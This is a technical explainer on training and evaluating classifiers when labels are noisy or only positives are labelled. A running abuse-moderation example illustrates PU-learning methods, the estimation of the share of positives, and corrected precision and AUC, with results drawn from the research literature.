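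His data also violate an assumption behind all these theorems, that every label carries some information. If the features show that a message is either a threat or an insult, its label is positive in both cases, so no classifier can learn from the labels which it is. Newer theory has the same limit. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) covers both class-conditional and instance-dependent noise, but for instance-dependent noise it assumes that, for every case, the chance of labelling a true positive as negative and the chance of labelling a true negative as positive add up to less than 1.

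### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers usually test these ideas by taking well-labelled data, making some of the labels wrong, retraining a classifier and evaluating it on labels they left unchanged. Menon and colleagues did this for the task of distinguishing handwritten 6s from 7s. They made labelling errors more likely for digits that were easier to confuse, and repeated the process 25 times at each noise level. They compared ridge regression, a standard linear method, with the Isotron, which also learns the shape of the curve that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

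| Wrong training labels | Accuracy, ridge regression | Accuracy, Isotron |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 39% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| 45% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

Both methods did well even with almost a third of the labels wrong. But a 6 and a 7 that were equally easy to confuse had the same chance of being mislabelled, so this was the kind of noise for which accuracy is safe to use. The researchers had also removed the digits closest to the boundary beforehand. The experiment supports the theory, but it provides little evidence about a positive class that gains a whole group of look-alikes.

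Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, used more realistic look-alikes. The data were Russian-language messages to a company's support chat, which a classifier sorts into about 250 intents, such as asking for a product's price or for its details. Tsymbalov replaced the labels of a growing share of the training messages with the intent closest in meaning, chosen by hand and from statistics on the classifier's errors, and retrained the classifier. Its quality on the test data declined gradually until about 70% of the labels had changed, then fell rapidly. Deleting training messages did more damage than relabelling the same share.

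The rapid fall came surprisingly late. If each intent had a single substitute, the substitute would become the more common label once more than half the labels had changed, and the classifier should then start to prefer it. Tsymbalov suggests that many messages fit more than one intent, and that some replacements corrected earlier mistakes. This is plausible, because the company's regular annotators agreed with more expert annotators only 80% of the time when judging whether the classifier had chosen the right intent. The result may therefore reflect ambiguity in the original labels as much as the classifier's tolerance of wrong ones. The design also differs from one-sided noise, because every replacement removes a correct example from one intent as well as adding a wrong one to another.

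Random mislabelling can give a similar pattern. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) trained classifiers to match short pieces of DNA to one of three viruses. They changed the labels of a random share of the 5,869 training sequences, from 0 to 95%, and tested the retrained classifiers on 6,000 others. A decision tree's predictions hardly changed. A random forest's began to diverge when about 75% of the labels were wrong, and a very small neural network behaved erratically with far fewer wrong labels. If a wrong label was equally likely to be either of the other two viruses, the correct label would stay the most common until two thirds were wrong, so the random forest's late breakdown is roughly as expected. Karr and Ruane call the results ambiguous, and they ran this experiment only once.

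Other researchers have tried to imitate human mistakes more closely. A common method gives each example its own chance of a wrong label by combining its features with random numbers. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) instead bases the mistakes on a model's predictions and its uncertainty about them. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes how to produce mistakes by degrading the input, for instance by blurring or covering part of an image, so that the cause of each mistake is known. Neither paper's method is designed to reproduce the mistakes readers make when they misunderstand a rule and so mislabel every case of a certain kind.

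That difference also matters for finding the mistakes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests a method that uses a trained model to score how suspicious each of its training labels is. One test changed 40% of the labels in certain classes of photograph to a similar class, such as from truck to automobile. The method ranked wrong labels above correct ones with an AUC of 0.992 on one collection and 0.935 on another. But 60% of the trucks still had the right label, so the model could learn to recognise trucks and detect the exceptions. The new readers marked every hostile message as positive, so Ben has no correctly labelled insults from which a model could learn to detect the wrong ones.

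Ben's best remedy is probably to have people reread the positives. Only positive labels can be wrong here, so the 9,600 negatives don't need checking. Rereading the 400 positives at 30 seconds a message would take one person less than three and a half hours, and Ben wouldn't need to know ρ or assume anything about how the mistakes arose. If there are too many positives to reread, people could check a random sample to estimate the share that are wrong, but this wouldn't identify which of the unchecked labels to correct.

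## When only the old positives are labelled

If Carla is right that the platform always wanted to find all abuse, both hostile messages and threats, then the 100 positive labels are correct, but 300 of the other 9,900 messages are unlabelled positives. This is the reverse of Ben's problem, because every positive label is correct but an unlabelled message may still be abusive.

The usual methods of positive-unlabeled (PU) learning work when the labelled positives are a fair sample of all positives, which Carla's threats are not.

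### Dividing by the labelling rate

Suppose for now that the readers had labelled a random 100 of the 400 abusive messages, about 25 of them threats and 75 hostile messages. Every abusive message would have had the same chance c of getting a label, here 25%, so the labels would be selected completely at random. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how to use this property.

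Train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled messages from unlabelled ones. Its score estimates the chance that a message has a label. For that to happen, the message must be abusive, which has probability η(x), and the readers must have picked it, which has probability c. So

chance of a label = c × η(x),

and dividing the score by c gives η(x). If 80% of the messages with a certain wording are abusive, 20% of them have a label, and 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. A platform that only wants a ranking can skip the division, which doesn't change the order. A platform that wants to flag everything with η(x) above 0.5 can set the threshold on the undivided score at 0.125.

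The same reasoning gives weights for the unlabelled messages in training. Of 100 messages with that wording, 80 are abusive and 20 have labels, so 60 of the 80 unlabelled ones are abusive. Elkan and Noto's second method enters each unlabelled message twice, here as a positive with weight 0.75 and as a negative with weight 0.25.

Both methods need c. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the scores of held-out labelled cases. If a case's features make it certain to be positive, η(x) = 1 and its score should be c. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points drawn from two Gaussian distributions, with a fifth of the positives labelled. The average over 20 labelled points was 0.193, against a true value of 0.2. If the features leave some doubt, η(x) is below 1 for some labelled cases and the average is too low.

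Their larger test used a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Its 2,453 records served as the labelled positives, and 4,906 random records from a general protein database served as the unlabelled pool. In earlier work they had found by hand that 348 records in the pool belonged in the specialised database. Both their methods beat the best previous one. But they calculated recall over the 2,453 known and 348 hidden positives together, so a classifier that missed every hidden positive could still have reached 88% recall.

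### One sample or two

The platform has a single collection of messages, some of them labelled, which researchers call the one-sample setting. In the two-sample setting, the labelled positives come from a different source than the unlabelled messages. For example, the platform might have a file of abusive messages from users' complaints and a separate random sample of 10,000 unlabelled messages.

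The two settings are easy to confuse, and their formulas differ. In the one-sample setting, the readers have taken 100 positives out of the pool, so 300 of the remaining 9,900 messages (3.03%) are abusive, compared with 4% of a fresh random sample.

Dividing by c also makes sense only with one sample. With two samples, the number of labelled messages depends on how large a file someone happened to collect. If the file doubles in size, the classifier learns double the odds of a label for every wording, even though no message has become more likely to be abusive. Elkan and Noto point out that the base rate can't be identified from two samples without further information, but can be identified from one sample if the labelling is random.

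### Counting errors without any negatives

Later methods estimate a classifier's errors directly. Classifier B flags 522 of the 10,000 messages and misses 17.5% of the abusive ones. If labelling is still random, it will on average miss 17.5% of the labelled ones too. If Carla knows that 400 messages are abusive, she can estimate that B misses 70 of them and catches 330. The other 522 − 330 = 192 flags must be false alarms. This gives her the correct total of 262 errors without any labelled negatives.

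To train a classifier this way, one replaces the error counts with a loss. Write b for the base rate under the broad definition, here 4%. The unbiased PU risk is

b × (average loss of labelled positives, treated as positive)
+ (average loss of the unlabelled sample, treated as negative)
− b × (average loss of labelled positives, treated as negative).

The first line measures misses. The second treats the whole sample as negative, which is wrong for the positives hidden in it, and the third subtracts what those positives added. (This is the two-sample form. With one sample, the second line must average over the labelled and unlabelled messages together, or the third will subtract 400 positives from a pool that contains 300.)

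The last two lines together estimate the loss on true negatives. That loss can't be below zero, but the estimate can. A neural network with enough parameters can memorise 100 labelled messages and give them very high scores, which makes their loss as negatives very large. The hidden positives in the unlabelled sample should have an equally large loss, which would cancel this out, but they still score low because the network has memorised particular messages instead of learning what abuse looks like. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so the estimate can keep falling. If the labelled messages reach an average loss of 50 as negatives and the unlabelled sample has an average loss of 0.1, the estimated loss on negatives is 0.1 − 0.04 × 50 = −1.9. Training keeps lowering this estimate while the classifier gets worse.

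Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, repair this by replacing the sum of the last two lines with zero whenever it is negative. Their algorithm trains on small batches of data, and when a batch gives a negative value, it also steps in the opposite direction so that the network unlearns some of what it has memorised.

They demonstrated the problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the unbiased risk, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on new digits stopped improving. The non-negative version ended with the lowest loss on new digits, below that of ordinary training with 100 labelled positives and 50 labelled negatives. In larger experiments on four collections, both methods had 1,000 labelled positives, and ordinary training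 also had about 250 to 560 labelled negatives. The non-negative version beat ordinary training on three collections and matched it on the fourth.

PU learning can beat ordinary training because unlabelled data are plentiful. Kiryo and colleagues cite a condition under which its error bound is the tighter one:

b/√(labelled positives) + 1/√(unlabelled cases) < (1 − b)/√(labelled negatives).

With 100 randomly labelled positives and a separate sample of 10,000 messages, the left side is 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.014. Ordinary training would need about 4,700 labelled negatives to match that.

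These experiments leave two gaps for Carla. First, between 40% and 50% of the cases in each collection were positive, far more than on the platform. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still starts from the same two estimators, but adapts them to rare positives that are hard to tell from negatives. Second, the method tested requires b as an input. Kiryo and colleagues tried values up to 20% too low or too high, and found that underestimates did more harm. Using the narrow base rate of 1% instead of the broad one would make b 75% too low.

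### Threats labelled, insults not

Carla's actual labels are not random. A quarter of the abusive messages have a label, as before, but the chance is 1 for threats and 0 for hostile messages. A classifier that learns to tell labelled messages from unlabelled ones is now just a threat detector. Dividing its scores by 0.25 gives results like these (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Score | Score / 0.25 | Chance of being abusive |
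|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious threat | 0.90 | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| "See you after school" | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| "Nobody here can stand you" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| A birthday greeting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Dividing a score of 0.9 by a c of 0.25 gives 3.6, which can't be a probability. Elkan and Noto note that a score above c is impossible if labelling is random, so this score proves that it wasn't. The insult is a worse problem because its result, 0.04, looks like a valid probability, and Carla can't tell from it that it should be 0.95.

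If she flags every message that scores above 0.5 after the division, she flags every message with more than a 12.5% chance of being a threat. Minimising the unbiased PU risk leads to the same rule if the model is flexible and there is plenty of data. Both methods therefore amount to lowering the threshold of a threat detector. A lower threshold will catch some hostile messages that resemble threats, along with more harmless ones, but it will not catch plain insults.

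The error counts are wrong too. Classifier A catches 80% of the labelled threats, so Carla would estimate that it catches 320 of the 400 abusive messages and misses 80. But it flags only 296 messages, so her estimate of its false alarms would be −24, which is impossible.

| Errors in 10,000 messages, broad definition | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 296 | 262 |
| PU estimate, random labels | 296 | 262 |
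| PU estimate, only threats labelled | 56 | 202 |
| Non-negative version, only threats labelled | 80 | 202 |

B makes fewer errors than A, but the estimates based only on threats make A look far better. Raising the −24 estimate to zero hardly helps, because unrepresentative labels, not memorising, made it negative. Doing so also removes a useful warning that something is wrong.

A better algorithm can't recover the broad class from the same data, because the data would be identical whether the platform wanted to detect threats and insults, threats and advertising, or threats alone. Positive-unlabelled (PU) methods can recover it only if some cases of each added kind are labelled, or if a further assumption makes up for the missing labels.

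"Kind" here means whatever the features can distinguish. Of 100 messages reading "See you after school", 30 are threats and 20 are taunts. The readers labelled only the threats, so 60% of the abusive messages with this wording have a label. Dividing the labelled fraction, 0.3, by 0.6 gives 0.5, the correct fraction of abusive messages. This correction accounts for the taunts because they share their wording with threats, but it requires knowing the 60%.

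### Labelling rates that depend on the message

The natural generalisation is to let the labelling rate vary with the features. Write e(x) for the chance that a positive case with features x gets a label. Then

chance of a label = e(x) × η(x).

If Carla knows e(x), she can weight each labelled case by 1/e(x). Suppose she reads a random tenth of the 9,900 unlabelled messages, which takes about eight hours at 30 seconds each. She can expect to find about 30 hostile messages, each with a weight of ten. Classifier A flags 12 of the 30, so she estimates that it catches 120 hostile messages in the pool and misses 180. Adding the 80 threats it catches and the 20 it misses gives 200 hostile messages caught and 200 missed. A flags 296 messages in total, so 96 are false alarms. Both error counts are correct here, but sampling error would make such estimates less accurate, and the sample could miss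 rare kinds of abuse. If only ten messages in the pool are insults in another language, for example, there is about a one-in-three chance that her sample includes none of them.

When e(x) is unknown, the data determine only the product of e(x) and η(x), and many pairs of values give the same product. Researchers therefore add assumptions about how the two are related. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes several. For example, the PUSB method assumes that ranking cases by their chance of being labelled gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being positive, and the PG method assumes that e(x) is a linear function of η(x).

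Neither assumption holds once the class is broadened. "I know where you park" is a threat half the time and otherwise innocent, so it has a 50% chance of being labelled and a 50% chance of being abusive. A plain insult is more likely to be abusive but less likely to be labelled, since it is almost certainly abusive and has almost no chance of a label. An obvious threat and an obvious insult can both have an η(x) near 1 but labelling rates of 1 and 0, so e(x) cannot be a function of η(x), linear or otherwise. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* also calls existing assumptions about labelling too restrictive and proposes a more general one, but a more general assumption would still have to account for cases that never get a label.

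### Adding confidence values

Kumagai and colleagues replace such assumptions with extra information. Each labelled positive comes with a confidence value r, the probability that a case with those features is positive, which might come from the share of annotators who called it positive. Since r equals η(x), e(x) is the chance of a label divided by r, and an ordinary classifier can estimate the chance of a label. A case that is certainly positive gets a weight of 2 if readers label half the cases like it, and 20 if they label 5% of them. The method then trains a model to rank cases so as to maximise AUC, without needing c or the base rate. The confidence values needn't be accurate probabilities as long as they put cases in the right order.

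The researchers used 5,000 training cases, of which 5 to 20% were positive, and labelled a tenth of the positives. For handwritten digits, the positive class was the odd numbers. They drew 90% of the labelled examples from 1s, 3s and 5s and 10% from 7s and 9s. The table gives the average AUC on test data.

| Task | With confidence | Same method, no confidence | Method that assumes random labelling | Unlabelled treated as negative |
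|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Clothing | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Vehicles or animals | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| House numbers | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| High blood pressure | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Confidence helps a little on most tasks, but the advantage over a method that assumes random labelling is never more than about 0.02. On blood pressure, every method is close to guessing. The confidence values were unusually good because they came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled cases, twice the size of the training set. Anyone who had those labels could use that classifier directly. Two collections of photographs had confidence values from human annotators instead. On one, the method did about as well as the same method without confidence (0.60 for both), and on the other,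 about as well as the method that assumes random labelling (0.83 for both).

The main limitation for a broadened class is the kind of bias tested. Assuming the five odd digits are equally common, the researchers labelled about 15% of the 1s, 3s and 5s and 2.5% of the 7s and 9s, so every odd digit had some chance of being labelled. The theory also assumes that e(x) is above zero for practically every positive case. Carla can use confidence values to weight each labelled threat, but she has no labelled insults to weight. Nearly all her threats would have a confidence close to 1 anyway, which is what the version without confidence assumes.

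### Positives that change while negatives stay the same

A classifier can be trained without labels on the new positives if the distribution of the negatives is known. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) uses an old unlabelled pool, a new unlabelled pool, and labelled positives representative of those in the old pool. The negatives must have the same distribution in both pools, but the positives can be completely different.

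Suppose last month's messages were either threats or harmless, and this month's also include many investment scams. In the simplest version, the first step uses ordinary PU learning to estimate the probability that each of last month's messages is harmless. Weighting the messages by that probability approximates a sample of harmless messages. This month's pool contains far more messages about guaranteed returns than that sample can account for, so the second step learns to flag them, even though nobody has labelled a scam.

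Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this and two related methods against ordinary non-negative PU learning. The figures are the percentages of new cases each method misclassified, and the last column gives the error rate of a classifier trained on labelled data from the new pool.

| Positives, old pool → new pool | Their three methods | Ordinary PU | Fully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd digits → all odd digits | 10.0–11.6% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
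| 7 and 9 → all odd digits | 7.1–9.4% | 35.1% | 2.8% |
| 1 and 3 → 5 and 7 | 3.1–4.0% | 30.9% | 1.1% |
| Spam from 2005 → spam from 2007 | 25.1–26.9% | 40.9% | 0.6% |

The second row closely resembles a broadening, because the old labels cover 7s and 9s and the target covers all five odd digits. Ordinary PU learning is wrong about 30% of the time, as a classifier would be if it missed every 1, 3 and 5 and made no other mistakes. The new methods cut the error to a fraction of that. In the first row, where nothing has changed, they do worse than the ordinary method.

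The spam test is harder because the legitimate emails changed too. Most of those from 2005 came from the energy company Enron, and most of those from 2007 came from a university server. The best new method misclassified 25% of the test emails, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of them were spam. All the methods need the share of positives in each pool, which the researchers supplied.

Carla's data break the assumption in a more basic way, because broadening a definition takes cases out of the negative class and so changes the negatives. In the digit experiment, the old pool contained no 1s, 3s or 5s, so the method could learn what negatives look like without them. Carla's old pool is full of insults. If she sets the share of positives in that pool to 1%, the first step treats the insults as negatives, and the second step doesn't pick them out when they appear again. If she sets it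 to 4%, the labelled threats are no longer representative of the positives in the old pool, which now include insults. The method is better suited to a platform facing a new kind of abuse than to one that has broadened its definition to cover messages it was already receiving.

### Two pools with different amounts of abuse

Carla could instead compare two forums, one with more abuse than the other, without using any labelled messages. Suppose 10% of the messages in the first forum are abusive and 2% in the second, and that "nobody likes you" appears in 5% of the messages in the first and 1% in the second. If abusive messages are alike in both forums, and so are non-abusive messages, the phrase must appear in half of all abusive messages (0.5 × 10% = 5% and 0.5 × 2% = 1%) and in no others.

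Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) turn this idea into a method for training classifiers in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*. They prove that no reweighting of the losses on a single unlabelled pool can in general recover a classifier's error rate. They also prove that two pools are enough if their base rates are different and known, and the base rate where the classifier will be used is also known. To illustrate this with two overlapping clouds of points, they drew one pool with 90% positives and another with 40%. The resulting boundary was almost identical to one learned from the same number of labelled points.

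Unlike the other methods, this one works for insults, but it relies on the strong assumption that abuse is alike in both forums. If one forum has mostly threats and the other mostly insults, the subtraction gives the wrong answer. Carla also can't learn the base rates from the unlabelled messages alone. She would probably have to read a random sample from each forum to estimate them, which would give her some labelled insults.

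## Estimating the share of positives and correcting reported precision

Most of the methods for Carla's problem need to know how common positives are. So does anyone who wants to report precision on unlabelled test data. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of a random set of known positives and 15% of an unlabelled pool. Correctly flagged cases make up α × recall of the pool, so

precision = α × recall / flag rate.

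If a classifier has 80% recall and labels 15% of the pool positive, its precision depends on α, the share of the pool that is actually positive. If α is 5%, precision is 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.15, or 27%. If α is 10%, precision is 53%, so a researcher who assumes twice as many positives reports twice the precision for the same classifier. Precision can't exceed 100%, so α can't exceed 0.15/0.8, or 18.75%, but any smaller share is consistent with these figures.

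### Why the data do not determine α

Suppose again that the readers had labelled a random selection of abusive messages, and Carla also has a fresh sample of 10,000 unlabelled messages, 400 of them abusive. Imagine a second platform where the messages are worded identically, but 200 of those 400 are jokes between friends. The labelled messages and the unlabelled sample look the same on both platforms, so no algorithm can work out from them whether α is 4% or 2%.

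The pool is a mixture of positives and negatives, and moving some of the positives into the "negative" component never changes the mixture (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023, *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*). So if a share of 4% fits the data, every smaller share fits too. Jain and White (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, call estimating the share "generally ill-defined" for this reason.

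However, there is a largest share that fits. Suppose the messages come in three kinds that the features can distinguish:

| Kind of message | Share of labelled positives | Share of the pool | Pool share / positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults and threats | 60% | 2.4% | 4% |
| Sarcastic remarks | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Everything else | 0% | 89.6% | – |

Open insults and threats make up 2.4% of the pool and at least 60% of the abusive messages in it. Abusive messages therefore make up at most 4% of the pool (2.4% / 0.6), which is the lowest ratio in the last column.

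This maximum is the true share if messages of some kind are always abusive. Researchers call the assumption irreducibility. Formally, the distribution of the negatives must not itself be a mixture that contains the distribution of the positives. Zhu and colleagues show that this is the same as requiring η(x) to come arbitrarily close to 1 for some cases. Otherwise,

largest share that fits = α / highest η(x).

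If only 80% of the open insults and threats were abusive and the rest were jokes, the whole group would make up 3% of the pool instead of 2.4%. The lowest ratio would then be 5%, although α would still be 4%. Every precision figure based on that ratio would be a quarter too high.

Irreducibility can hold even when some cases are borderline, because it needs only one unmistakable kind of positive. Broadening the class can't violate it, because broadening never lowers η(x). If the class grows from threats to all abuse, for example, an unmistakable threat is still an unmistakable positive. The assumption is doubtful when the whole class is borderline, as "disrespectful messages" might be if readers disagree even about the worst ones. One of Zhu and colleagues' examples is predicting who will buy a product, where no set of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain.

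### Searching for the lowest ratio

Real messages have too many features to sort into three kinds. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, sort cases by a classifier's score instead. Their method, Best Bin Estimation, trains a classifier to tell labelled positives from unlabelled cases, then scores held-out cases from both groups. For every threshold, it divides the share of unlabelled cases above the threshold by the share of labelled positives above it. This ratio is the flag rate divided by recall, the same ceiling on α as in the opening example. The method looks for the threshold with the lowest ceiling.

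With classifier B's scores, the ceilings might look like this (the two stricter rows are invented):

| Threshold | Recall | Flag rate | Ceiling on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 82.5% | 5.22% | 6.3% |
| Stricter | 50% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Strictest | 2% | 0.08% | 4.0% |

The estimate is exact if every flag is correct at some threshold, a condition Garg and colleagues call the pure positive bin property. Otherwise the ceiling is too high by (1 − α) × false-positive rate / recall.

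The examples above the strictest threshold have the highest proportion of positives, but the ceiling calculated there is also the most affected by chance. Of 100 labelled positives, about two should score above that threshold. If four do, the ceiling falls from 4% to 2%. The method therefore adds a margin of error, inversely proportional to recall, to each threshold's ceiling and picks the threshold with the lowest total.

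That makes the method conservative when positives are rare. With 100 labelled positives, 10,000 unlabelled messages and a 90% confidence level, the margin is about 18 percentage points at B's current threshold and 30 at the stricter one. Of the three thresholds, the method would pick the current one and estimate α at 6.3%, which implies that B's precision is 100% when it is really 63%. With 100,000 labelled positives and 100,000 unlabelled messages, it would pick the stricter threshold and estimate α at 4.2%. Adding borderline cases to the positive class makes α harder to estimate, even though irreducibility still holds. If unmistakable cases fall from half of the positives to a tenth, the margin at the pure threshold grows fivefold.

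Garg and colleagues got their lowest errors from an extension called (TED)ⁿ, which alternates between estimating α and training. After each estimate, it sets aside that share of the unlabelled cases, starting with those that look most positive, and trains on the rest as negatives. This makes the network less likely to memorise hidden positives as negatives. The table gives the average error in percentage points when half of the unlabelled cases were positive. DEDPUL and AlphaMax are earlier estimators that also work on a classifier's scores, and the last column shows Elkan and Noto's averaging method.

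| Data | (TED)ⁿ | Best Bin Estimation | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7 | 12 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Photographs in two groups of five classes | 2.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 17 | 22.6 |

The other four methods even had an advantage, because the researchers used the true labels to decide when to stop training them. But (TED)ⁿ did worse than DEDPUL with a simpler network on the grouped photographs, with an error of 22.5 points compared with 13.8.

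An error of 2.6 percentage points in the estimated share of positives changes the estimated precision by about 5% when half of the pool is positive. The same error would change it by 65% if 4% of the pool were positive.

### When no case is certain

Zhu and colleagues offer a remedy for classes without unmistakable cases, but it requires outside knowledge. Suppose Carla reads some of the open insults and threats and finds that 80% are abusive and the rest are jokes, so she randomly discards a fifth of the 300 such messages in the pool. The remaining 240 make up 2.41% of the 9,940 messages left, and dividing by 60% gives a ratio of 4.02%. Multiplying by the share of the pool she kept, 99.4%, gives the correct 4%.

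Zhu and colleagues tested this subsampling with four existing estimators on ten tasks that violated irreducibility, with true shares from 10% to 75%. Without subsampling, the estimates were too high on average in 37 of the 40 combinations of estimator and task, as expected from the theory. Subsampling reduced the average error in 38 of the 40. It cut DEDPUL's error from 4.5 to 1.3 percentage points in estimating how much of a gamma-ray measurement came from caesium-137.

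Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, proposed a method that needs no outside knowledge. It regroups the data by moving the most positive-looking cases into the positive class. They prove that this does no harm when irreducibility holds and reduces the bias when it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues accept the theorem but object that Yao and colleagues ran a different method in practice. That method copies the 10% of the pool that looks most positive into the labelled sample, which always lowers the estimate, even when it was already right. On the gamma-ray task, it increased DEDPUL's error to 11.7 points. On Carla's sample, it would copy 1,000 messages, at least 600 of them harmless.

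According to *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), an older penalised estimator removes systematic overestimation. A penalty may correct an estimator's own bias, but it can't distinguish two platforms with identical data.

Many researchers avoid estimating the share of positives. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes that the share is known and cites estimators from 2015 to 2021 for when it isn't. *Learning from N-Tuple Data with M Positive Instances* (2025) also uses a known share in its main experiments. When the share is unknown, its procedure estimates it and then tries values above and below the estimate. That seems sensible, because it shows how far the results depend on the estimate.

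### Correcting the reported figures

Once α is available, the corrections take little algebra. Jain and colleagues start from the fact that the flags in the pool come from positives and negatives:

flag rate = α × recall + (1 − α) × false-positive rate.

A random set of labelled positives gives recall directly, so the false-positive rate is

(flag rate − α × recall) / (1 − α).

For classifier B this gives 2%, in line with the 192 false alarms counted earlier. Precision follows from the formula at the start.

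The formula used earlier, (measured AUC − α/2)/(1 − α), corrects the AUC. It holds because a labelled positive is as likely to score above a hidden positive as below it.

Jain and colleagues also allow for mistakes among the labelled positives. Suppose Carla's labelled messages come from users' complaints and only a share β of them are really abusive. Then

measured recall = β × recall + (1 − β) × false-positive rate.

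Together with the equation for the flag rate, this makes two equations with two unknowns:

recall = [(1 − α) × measured recall − (1 − β) × flag rate] / (β − α)

false-positive rate = [β × flag rate − α × measured recall] / (β − α).

If 80% of the complaints are justified, B flags 66.4% of them. The first formula gives (0.96 × 0.664 − 0.2 × 0.0522)/0.76 = 82.5%, its true recall, and the second gives 2% again. The AUC formula becomes

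true AUC − ½ = (measured AUC − ½) / (β − α).

Estimating both α and β requires a stronger assumption, mutual irreducibility, which means that neither class's distribution contains the other's. The smaller β − α is, the more dividing by it magnifies any mistake.

Jain and colleagues tested the corrections on 12 data sets, hiding the labels of most positives and all negatives. With the true α and β, the corrections removed most of the error. With AlphaMax's estimates, they usually still helped, but they increased the error on data about a bank's customers. About 9.5% of the unlabelled customers were positive, and the estimate of β − α was off by 24 percentage points on average. The classifier's true AUC was 0.88. The uncorrected estimate was 0.84, and the direct correction with estimated shares gave about 1. The estimated area under the precision-recall curve was off by 0.16 without correction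 and by 0.38 with it.

Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, extend the corrections to accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between the flags and the true classes. They first work through a case in which each class follows a bell curve, α is 25%, β is 75% and one case in ten has a label:

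| Measure | Best true value | At threshold | Best measured value | At threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 5 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

At a threshold of 5, the classifier flags practically nothing. Its measured accuracy is still 90%, because 90% of the cases are unlabelled and all of those count as negative. The measured balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation are far too low, but the threshold that maximizes them is still the right one. Ramola and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided the labelled cases are representative of their classes.

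They also ran simulations on 14 biomedical data sets. The corrected figures were nearly perfect when computed with the true shares of positives. Using AlphaMax's estimates instead generally made the classifier look slightly better than it was, as one would expect if AlphaMax tends to overestimate the share of positives.

### Bounds instead of single figures

Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compute a range for each figure. They put a confidence interval around recall at every cut-off, then calculate the fewest and most false alarms compatible with that interval.

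A recall of 82.5% estimated from 100 randomly labelled positives has a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 90%. If 400 of the 10,000 messages are abusive, between 300 and 360 of B's 522 flags are correct, and its precision is between 57% and 69%. If Carla knows only that α is between 3% and 5%, the precision could be anywhere from 43% to 86%. In this example, uncertainty about α affects the precision estimate more than the small number of labels does.

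Claesen and colleagues tested their bounds on 40,000 cases, half of them positive, with labels on 1,000 of the positives. The bounds were close to the true curves, though wider for precision than for the false-positive rate. Some medical researchers can take the share of positives from published figures. For instance, health-insurance records miss many people with diabetes, but researchers can find the disease's prevalence in the literature.

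Claesen and colleagues also warn that changing the assumed α can reverse the ranking of two models. In their example, model 2 has the higher AUC when α is zero (73.2% against 72.5%), but model 1 does when α is 10% (75.5% against 74.7%). This is hard to reconcile with the AUC formula above, which never changes the order of two models and, at an α of 10%, would give 75.8% for model 2 and 75.0% for model 1. The reversal may come from cut-offs where the pool has too few highly ranked cases to supply the positives the method requires. That would suggest that the assumed share is too high or the labels aren't random.

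A wrong estimate of α, the share of positives, can change which classifier appears to make fewer errors. With α at 4%, classifier A makes 296 errors and B makes 262. If Carla assumed 3%, A would still seem to make 296 errors, but B would seem to make 327 because more of its flags would count as false alarms. The order of their precisions would not change, since a wrong α multiplies both by the same factor.

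### How researchers test these classifiers

*Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 papers from 2002 to 2021. Forty-two of them took fully labelled data, hid the labels of some positives during training, and tested the classifier on fully labelled data. This avoids estimating α for the test, but the results may not carry over to data that really lack labels. Nine of the 42 papers tried only one proportion of hidden positives, which ranged across papers from 15% of the positives to all but one of them.

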